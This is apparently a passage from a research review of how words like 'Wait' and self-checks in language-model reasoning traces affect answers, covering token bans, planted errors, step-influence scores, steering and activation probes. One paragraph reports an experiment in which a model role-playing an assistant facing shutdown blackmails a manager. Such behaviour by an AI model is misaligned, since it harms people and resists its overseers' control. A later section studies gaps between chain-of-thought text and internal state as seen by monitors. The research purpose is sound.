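The small changes in the first three rows mean little. Each AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each test five times, so a change of two percentage points is three correct answers out of 150. The losses of 9 to 17 points on AIME 2025 in the last four rows are much too large to dismiss.

Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on these words and that models trained by reinforcement learning do not. This is plausible because a model fine-tuned on traces has learned to use the words to move between steps, and it cannot adapt to a sudden ban. In the experiment by Kou and colleagues where "Wait" disappeared during reinforcement learning, the model had 400 training steps to learn to work without it.

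But the contrast within the Qwen3 family may be exaggerated. Without the ban, Qwen3-32B scored lower on AIME 2025 than all three of its smaller relatives, which suggests that its baseline was too low. With the ban, the four models scored between 57% and 64%, in order of size. If the 32B model's usual score is closer to 80%, the ban lowered it about as much as it lowered the other models' scores.

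Accuracy mostly fell outside mathematics. It fell in all eight comparisons on images, by 0.1 to 7.3 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 6.1 points on GPQA's science questions. On video, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on one benchmark and stayed the same on the other.

Even so, banning the words reduced accuracy far less than skipping the reasoning trace did. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B with a statement that it had already finished thinking, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

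The published traces show why the ban is fairly mild. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B derived the same result five times without the ban. With the ban, it still rejected an impossible solution and checked the final numbers in both equations, but only once. In another example, a vision model still expressed the meanings of English words the ban had removed, writing the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other" in the middle of English sentences.

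### A wider ban, with controls

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried to suppress a longer list of words in the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. They either instructed the model in the prompt to use formal language and avoid the words, or banned the tokens.

They report results as *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

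$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

averaged over all problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts, the first model almost certainly solves both problems, while the second still solves only one. A high pass@16 therefore rewards variety, but it helps a user only if there is some way to recognize the right answer among the 16.

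The 7B model's results on two sets of mathematics problems point both ways:

| | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 21.6% | 48.1% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Instruction | 23.3% | 46.7% | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Token ban | 23.4% | 58.8% | 89.5% | 98.3% |

On AIME, the token ban barely changed single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) but greatly increased the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. On GSM8K's school problems, both methods lowered single-attempt accuracy. The drop was larger for the 1.5B model on AIME, where pass@1 fell from 15.1% to 10.1% with the token ban and to 6.7% with the instruction.

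To test whether these effects were specific to reflective words, Yu and colleagues also banned random words and, separately, other words that the model used as often as the reflective ones. Banning the reflective words gave a higher pass@1 than either control in every comparison. With the token ban, for example, the 7B model scored 23.4% on AIME when reflective words were banned, compared with 20.1% for random words and 20.5% for frequency-matched ones.

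Some of the control words are hard to avoid in a mathematical solution. The random list includes "value", "result" and "total", and some frequency-matched lists include "number" and "answer". So the comparison shows that reflective words are easier to do without than words like these. It doesn't show that removing reflective words helps, and on GSM8K removing them didn't help when the model had only one attempt at each problem.

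### Checking without the words

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response contained reflection. The 7B model still checked its work under the token ban. In one GSM8K response, without using any of the banned words, it wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

On GSM8K, the instruction removed reflection from most of the 7B model's reflective responses, while the token ban removed it from almost none. The instruction also lowered single-attempt accuracy more, by 3.5 points compared with 1.7 for the ban. This is some evidence that the checking itself is useful, though the instruction also changed the style of the whole response, and only one judge model labeled the reflection. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the instruction made "wait" more common in some cases.

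### A short limit and a broad list

Much of the ban's apparent benefit may come from the length limit. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which favors any change that makes traces shorter. In the NoWait experiments, where the limit was 32,768 tokens, the same 7B model wrote an average of 7,755 tokens per AIME 2024 problem. Most of those responses probably wouldn't have fit within the shorter limit.

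The baseline scores also suggest that many responses never reached an answer. Without any ban, the 1.5B model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, which is lower than random guessing would score (about 10%, since most questions have ten choices).

The two studies got opposite results for the 7B model on AIME 2024. Its accuracy fell by 8 points under NoWait and rose by 1.8 points under the token ban of Yu and colleagues. The different length limits could explain this, since an unfinished response scores zero and a shorter trace is more likely to finish. But the word lists also differ, so a fair test would use the same list with both limits.

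Yu and colleagues chose banned words that often open reflective sentences, but their list includes "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Consider", which also open ordinary steps in a calculation, such as "Let $x$ be the number of apples". When banning the whole list changes accuracy, it is impossible to tell how much of the change comes from losing "wait" and "hmm" and how much from losing ordinary ways to begin a sentence.

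### Making a model continue with "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *s1*, also by blocking a token. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Whenever the fine-tuned model was about to end its reasoning, a program could block the end marker and add "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again, and answers three.

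Adding "Wait" raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The improvement had leveled off by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the end of the trace too often could also send the model into a loop.

Muennighoff and colleagues then compared different words, blocking the end of the trace twice each time:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
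| Model stops by itself | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Forced to continue, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The second row, in which the model continues without an added word, is the kind of control that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's forced second attempt lacked. Continuing this way made the model worse on two of the three tests, so the added words apparently help it use the extra text. But "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. Compared with letting the model stop on its own, adding "Wait" gained one AIME problem, four science questions and nothing on MATH-500.

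Muennighoff and colleagues also show accuracy rising with trace length. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of such a rise to the points where the experimenter cuts the trace short. Cutting a trace lowers accuracy below the model's normal level, so removing the cut looks like an improvement. In the same analysis, adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could switch back and forth between solutions.

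### Gains followed by decline

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" for much longer. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and tests.

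Their explanation is that each "Wait" spreads the model's answers more widely. They illustrate it with a simplified case in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread $a$, and the reward follows another with spread $b$. If the centers of the two curves are a distance $d$ apart, the average reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad\text{where } s^2=a^2+b^2.$$

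With $b=0.5$, the formula gives:

| Spread of answers | Average reward, typical answer off by 2 | Average reward, typical answer on target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Some spread in the answers helps when the typical answer is wrong, because a few land near the target, but with too much spread most answers miss. If the typical answer is already right, any additional spread hurts. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion caused by randomness rather than better reasoning.

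This explains the decline better than the gains. In real mathematics problems, a number close to the right one gets no credit, and random variation rarely produces the exact answer. To go from 82.2% to 87.3%, the model had to fix more than a quarter of its wrong answers, even if it changed no right answers to wrong ones, so some of the early "Waits" probably led to real corrections.

They also measured the spread directly, by sampling several answers after each "Wait" and calculating the entropy. On MATH-500, the entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%. The increase probably reflects differences in wording as well as in answers, because with 78.3% of answers right, the wrong ones would have to be spread over more than a thousand values per problem to produce an entropy of 3.0.

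Ghosal and colleagues compared two ways to use 16,000 tokens with the small model on GSM8K. Taking the most common answer from several independent traces raised accuracy by about 10 points, whereas one long trace with many added "Waits" lowered it by about 12.

### "Wait" after a planted mistake

Adding "Wait" should help most when there is an error that the model would otherwise ignore. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this on 14 conventional models, which don't write long traces, by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the mistake. When the same sentence appeared as the model's own answer, the model stopped without correcting it.

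Tsui measures this difference as a blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the model's own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. At that average, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error reaches it 28.4% of the time after its own. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

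The models must already have been able to correct these errors, since they did so when the user made them. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common training sets for conventional models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

This is strong evidence that "Wait" can trigger a real correction, but the test favors the word in two ways. Every response contains an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Many of the errors are also easy to recognize. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

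Reasoning models have less to gain, because they often write "Wait" unprompted. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct traces by nine such models at five points and let the models continue. They used seven kinds of disturbance:

- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
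- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The models usually recovered and reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. A classifier found doubt in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share jumped right after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Models also expressed doubt when nothing was wrong. After a correct step by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. Models seem to write "Wait" when text doesn't fit what came before, whether or not it contains a mistake. Doubt increased less after harmless changes than after errors or irrelevant text, however, so it was still some indication of whether something was wrong.

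Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When a conventional model rewrote the trace in a more confident style, the share of doubtful sentences in the continuation fell to 7.6%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disturbance. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. But the rewriting changed much more than the doubt, and in most models it also shortened the rest of the trace, so the experiment doesn't establish which change lowered accuracy.

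Adding "Wait" after each disturbance is a more direct test. On logic problems, it raised the share of problems that models usually solved by the following amounts, averaged over the models:

| Disturbance | Gain when early in the trace | Gain when late in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of unrelated reasoning | 20.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| False fact | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
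| Wrong step | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Correct step by another model | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |

The word helped most where the model might otherwise have followed the new topic. After a wrong step, it added very little, because these models usually identified the mistake anyway. An extra "Wait" is useful mainly to a model that wouldn't have checked its work without it. This fits with the much larger effect Tsui found in conventional models, which seldom wrote such words about their own errors.

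### Information about the answer

Some researchers have found "Wait" at the most informative points of a trace, which is surprising if models can often do without it. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity at each token with its internal representation of the right answer to estimate the mutual information between them. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If four answers are equally likely and the internal activity rules out two of them, it provides one bit of information about the answer.

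Their estimate stayed low for most of a trace and jumped at a few points, which made up at most 5% of the tokens. At these peaks, the model was often about to write "So", "Hmm" or "Wait", but also "Let", "The" or "Okay". Banning the words found at the peaks clearly lowered accuracy on mathematics, while banning the same number of other words, chosen at random, had little effect.

Differences in the models and the word lists could explain why this seems to contradict the NoWait results. Five of the six models that Qian and colleagues examined were fine-tuned on R1's traces, and such models also did badly under NoWait. Their word list includes "So", "Since" and "Therefore", which connect the steps of an argument and which NoWait did not remove.

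The choice of control words also matters. If Qian and colleagues drew their random words from the whole vocabulary, banning them would have done little because most would rarely have appeared in a solution anyway. Yu and colleagues found that banning other words the model used just as often hurt more than banning reflective words. The damage that Qian and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from banning common words, regardless of the information that accompanied them.

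The model computes the internal activity that peaks at "Wait" before it writes the word, from the text already there, so the peak does not mean that the word supplies the information. Banning "Wait" at that point leaves the activity intact, and the model can use it to choose another continuation. Qian and colleagues saw this when a model that could not write "Wait" wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy sometimes recovered slightly.

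The peaks may also reflect the beginning of a trace more than later checks. The analyzed traces averaged about 510 tokens, and exactly 512 for the largest model, which suggests that they were cut off at 512. Much of the repeated checking in a long trace would come after that point.

The bans and the peaks are therefore compatible if "Wait" often marks a useful moment but other words can take its place. Nobody has yet tested this by banning only words such as "wait" and "hmm" in both kinds of model, giving the models enough tokens to finish, and comparing the results with bans on control words that are equally common and equally easy to replace.

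## Altering steps to see whether the answer depends on them

To see what one particular check contributed, researchers alter that step and keep the rest of the trace as the model wrote it. If the model gives the same answer whatever the step contains, the step may be decorative, meaning it has almost no causal effect on the answer. Banning "Wait" can't show what a single check contributed, because it affects everything the model writes afterwards.

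In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a score for how much the answer depends on each sentence in a reasoning trace. A 2026 revision applies the score to newer open-weight models and finds that many of their steps, including some self-checks, hardly affect the answer.

### The True-Thinking Score

The experimenters compute the score by forced answering. They add "The final result is" after the step in question and record the probability of the model's original answer, the one it gives after the complete trace. They do this with the step as written, then again with each of its numbers shifted at random by one, two or three. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

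A step might look dispensable only because earlier steps contain the same information. The experimenters therefore repeat the comparison after shifting the numbers in all the earlier steps too. Let $y$ be the original answer, $C$ the earlier steps and $s$ the step itself, with $C'$ and $s'$ for the altered versions. The two comparisons give

$$N=P(y\mid C,s)-P(y\mid C,s'),\qquad S=P(y\mid C',s)-P(y\mid C',s').$$

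$N$ measures necessity, or how much the answer depends on the step when everything before it is intact. $S$ measures sufficiency, or how far the step can lead the model to the answer when the steps before it are wrong. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two:

$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N|+|S|\big)$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula ignores signs, a step that leads the model away from its original answer counts as much as one that leads toward it.

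In an invented example, a model works out how many pencils remain when someone takes 5 from 3 boxes of 12. It gets 36, then 31, and writes "Wait, let me check: 3 × 12 − 5 = 31". The altered check might read "4 × 14 − 4 = 33". Forced answers give 31 with these probabilities:

| Earlier steps | Check as written | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Altered | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

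The score is (0.04 + 0.56)/2 = 0.30. The check makes little difference when the earlier steps are right, but it usually corrects the answer when they are wrong. If the check had no effect in the second row, both probabilities there might be 0.06, and the score would fall to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative only if its score is 0.005 or below, which means it changes the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less.

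### How many steps score close to zero

On MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes, the shares of decorative steps were high:

| Model | Decorative steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% |

Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps, but size can't be the whole explanation. Kimi-K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as the Nemotron model.

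A few steps account for most of the measured influence. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved AIME problems, its steps had a mean influence score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, including 2.3% that scored above 0.7. Those steps alone contribute at least 0.028 to that mean, so the others must add almost nothing.

Calculations made up most of the low-scoring steps, but some self-checks also scored close to zero. In one example, a model calculates that the side of an octagon is $10\sqrt{2}-10$, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and recomputes the expression to more decimal places, and the result still rounds to 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

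A useful step can still score low, because the experimenters make the model answer immediately after it. Two steps into a ten-step solution, a model may have little chance of answering correctly, whether or not the second step has been altered. That step would then score near zero even if the remaining eight depended on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, which is consistent with this effect.

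On easy problems, the score can be low because the model can answer from the question alone. In a trigonometry problem with the answer $\cot x$, altering a check changed the probability of that answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether the earlier steps were intact or altered. When the earlier steps are wrong, the model may still be certain of $\cot x$ regardless of the trace, in which case it doesn't need the check. Or the altered steps may have misled it completely, in which case it ignored a check it needed. The score is the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate.

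### Removing the low-scoring steps

Steps that look dispensable one at a time may still matter together. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed many steps at once from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and prompted the model with what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. This suggests that much of the text was redundant by the time the trace was complete. However, if the remaining half still contained the answer, the model could have copied it.

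Training a model to write shorter traces is a harder test, because the model then has to find the answer without the missing steps. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. They compared the result with two other ways to shorten traces:

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
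| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Traces with less important words removed | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| The model's own concise traces | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Traces without low-scoring steps | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper claims that this training reduced reasoning length by 66%, but its own figures show a fall from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The 66% is apparently the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, the cut was 20%.

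Even the smaller reduction is useful, since accuracy on MATH did not fall. The 11-point gain on GSM8K is harder to interpret because the starting accuracy of 76% is low; a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 91% on the same kind of problem in the token-ban experiments by Yu and colleagues. Part of the gain may have come from better formatting or from finishing in time more often.

### Steering a model toward a step

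Zhao and colleagues also looked for a difference in the model's internal activity between steps it used and steps it didn't. They averaged the activity at steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the average at steps scoring 0. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it processes a step should make it rely on that step more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. Changing a model's behavior this way is called steering.

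In one test, the model gave the right answer even though a step contained altered numbers, and the researchers steered it toward the altered step to see whether its answer became wrong. In the other, an altered step had misled the model, and they steered it away to see whether the right answer returned. As a control, they used random patterns of the same strength. The table shows how often the answer changed on MATH:

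| Model | Toward the step | Random control | Away from the step | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The researchers had extracted the pattern from different problems, so it isn't specific to these questions. The evidence is much stronger for steering toward a step than for steering away from it. Random interference also often restored the right answer, almost as often as deliberate steering in the Llama model. All the figures come from whichever layer of the model gave the largest effect.

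Steering also worked on self-checks that a model had ignored. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the earlier steps were wrong and a later check was right, but the model still gave a wrong answer. Steering the model toward the check produced the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. So the check had often contained information that the model could have used but didn't, much as Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 after its own algebra had given 24. Because the researchers chose only failures, the result doesn't show how often models ignore a correct check.

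### Steps after the model has settled on an answer

A model may settle on an answer well before its trace states one. To study the steps in between, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated the probability of the right answer from the model's internal activity after each step. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 30%, then looked for later steps at which it moved by less than 2 percentage points.

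The committed answer never changed in 314 responses with 1,704 such steps. At 90.1% of the steps, the probability moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that real checking would have changed the answer at least sometimes, so these steps must be empty continuation.

Much of this result comes from the selection rule. A step that overturned the answer would have moved the probability by far more than 2 points, so it could not have been among the 1,704. The sample shows that some post-commitment steps have no effect, but it provides little evidence of how often such steps do have an effect.

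Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced the text of a post-commitment step with text of the same length from another response. Across 1,733 responses, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The post-commitment steps therefore mattered less, though replacing almost any single step did little harm.

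The effect also depended on the task. On logical deduction puzzles, cutting the trace at a post-commitment step gave accuracy 8 points higher than cutting it a step or two away, but there was no such benefit on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, replacing the supposedly empty text lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the model was evidently still using it.

### When a check has nothing to find

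The main objection to all these measurements is that a sound check of correct work changes nothing, so they can show a check's value only when there is an error to catch. The same problem affects studies that label steps by their results. Long and colleagues, for example, used labeling instructions that put confirming a correct result in the same category as missing a real error.

The objection applies only partly to the True-Thinking Score, because half of the score comes from traces with altered earlier steps, where a check has errors to catch. The half with intact earlier steps is harder to interpret. Altering the numbers in a correct check turns it into a false alarm, and a model that recognizes this and keeps its answer gets the same low value as a model that never used the check.

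Even when the reasoning contains errors, forcing an answer after the first sentence of a check gives the check little chance to correct them. A useful check often takes several sentences, as the model recalculates, finds that two results disagree, and works out which one is wrong. When von Recum and colleagues planted mistakes and let reasoning models continue writing, the models usually recovered.

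Li and colleagues added a check themselves by writing "Wait, let me verify each step" after a complete response and having the model produce a correction. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 40% on 40 questions from GPQA-Diamond, but fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA. This fits the idea that checks help most when there are mistakes to find. But random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, so a score of 0% suggests that the original responses contained no readable answer, and the second pass may have helped mainly by supplying one.

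### Resampling a sentence and letting the model finish

Another way to measure a sentence's influence is to let the model replace it and finish the trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning.

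If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations with the original sentence that end in answer $a$, and $p'(a)$ is the share with a different sentence, the importance of the original is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one appears 90% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. The sentence's importance is then $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.9)+0.6\log_2(0.6/0.1)$, or about 1.08 bits.

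Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten difficult MATH problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", affected the answer more than calculations and recalled facts did. With forced answering, calculations mattered most. The researchers found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

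One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which gives 20. It then decides to recheck and, in its thirteenth sentence, begins to convert the number to decimal. This leads to the right answer, which is 19 because the first digit needs only three binary digits. In the resampled continuations, accuracy rises sharply at the thirteenth sentence. Forced answering does not show this rise because the model has not yet done the conversion.

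This is good evidence that some reconsideration affects the answer, but the test conditions favored such an effect. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and they left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. That excludes most of the late confirmations that other studies call overthinking. Sentences that verified an earlier calculation, which were counted separately from backtracking, also had lower importance. The results are therefore compatible with many late checks having no effect on the answer.

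### Ideas that come back after removal

Resampling can make a sentence look unimportant even if its idea is essential, because the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until they had continuations in which the idea never reappeared, and compared the original trace only with those.

The test used a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI assistant, and the model playing the assistant can blackmail the manager responsible. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no influence on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. As with "Wait", the most striking text did not necessarily affect the outcome.

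Macar and colleagues also inserted expressions of doubt, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", into the traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces changed the model's decisions very little. Similar sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. A sentence from elsewhere may fit the surrounding text badly, and the model often ignores it. Such edits can therefore make a kind of step look less influential than it is.

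This criticism applies less strongly to the mathematics experiments of Zhao and colleagues. When Macar and colleagues repeated their test on MATH problems, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the following text 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for sentences the model wrote. They also tested inserted sentences, and altering numbers may disturb a trace less.

Their evidence on backtracking itself is indirect. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with the hint than without it, and the model moved gradually toward the suggested answer, usually with no single decisive sentence. The hint may have made the model less likely to reconsider. If so, a missing "Wait" can contribute to a wrong answer, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

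### Similar checks with different effects

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two checks that are almost impossible to tell apart by reading. While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark didn't change its chance of reaching the right answer, but the second led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

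The researchers apply the idea of an *advantage*, which GRPO uses for whole answers, to single steps:

$$A=Q-V$$

$V$ is the chance of reaching the original answer when the model continues from just before the step, and $Q$ is the chance when it continues from just after it. They estimated each from 50 continuations. An estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so they looked for lasting shifts across a trace instead of relying on single differences. They called a step consequential if it probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

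Consequential steps were rare, occurring at a rate of about 2% in Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off and even less often with it on. In correct responses without the reasoning mode, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were most often consequential. With reasoning on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were. Because the overall rates were so low, most self-checks still had little effect.

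A step can also have a low advantage because the model takes it reliably. Suppose a model has made a mistake that would lead to a wrong answer, but in 95% of continuations it writes a check and fixes the mistake. The check raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%, an advantage of only 5 points, so the step doesn't count as consequential, even though the model would always fail without checking. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage.

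Du and colleagues also found that with the reasoning mode on, 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onward, up from 24% with it off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But a model that needs hundreds of steps and nearly always completes them correctly would also have a high chance of success at the first step. The finding therefore shows that the outcome was predictable, but it doesn't show that the model could have skipped those steps.

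Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading the text. Ordinary judge models did poorly. Models trained for the task did better on incorrect responses, but they usually picked the wrong steps in correct ones. In correct responses to problems like those in their training, only 8–16% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. Even a perfect judge would have reached only about 72% on this measure, because the measurements were noisy.

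The text of a reasoning trace may not contain enough information to show which steps are important. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the important steps can be identified from a model's internal activity, but not accurately from the text alone.

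## Reading the answer from the model's internal activity

Altering a trace may disturb the reasoning that researchers want to measure. A probe avoids this problem because it predicts the final answer from the internal activity of a model that is working normally. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for "performative" reasoning, in which the model's activity already strongly indicates one answer while its text still reads as if it were searching for one. They found much more of it on easy questions than on hard ones.

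The researchers use "performative" only to describe a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state, not to imply deception. They explain this in *Reasoning Theater*, a summary published by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work.

### Three ways to predict the coming answer

The main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test called MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond. All questions had four answer choices. At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer by three methods:

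- An *attention probe* used the model's internal activity up to that point.
- *Forced answering* ended the reasoning there and compared the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- A *text-only monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer the model seemed to favor, or "N/A" if the text gave no indication. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

An ordinary linear probe uses the activity at a single token. An attention probe combines the activity at all tokens so far and learns which ones deserve the most weight. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that describes the activity at token $i$, a simple version gives answer $c$ the following score after $t$ tokens:

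$$\text{score}_c=\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_i\,(v_c\cdot h_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{q\cdot h_j}}.$$

Training determines $q$, which sets the weights, and one $v_c$ for each answer. The probe can then give most of the weight to a few informative tokens among hundreds. The researchers trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work anywhere in a trace.

Across all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time on average, while a linear probe did so 31.9% of the time, not much better than guessing. The answer therefore seems to be readable only at particular tokens.

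The probe might learn to answer the questions itself rather than read the model's answer. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But that result was almost inevitable, since random labels teach a probe nothing that applies to new questions. Forced answering is more reassuring because the model itself produces the early answer.

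### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did far better than chance from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a "performativity rate", the average difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves over the course of a trace:

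| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures the difference in how fast the methods improve, not in how accurate they are. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The monitor gains 0.60 and the probe 0.15, so the rate is about 0.45. If the probe instead rises from 50% to 80% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the rate is zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout.

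R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that its text and activity became more informative at the same pace. The text may still have revealed less than the activity did. Only R1 showed almost no gap. GPT-OSS's rate on GPQA-Diamond, the harder test, was still about half its rate on MMLU.

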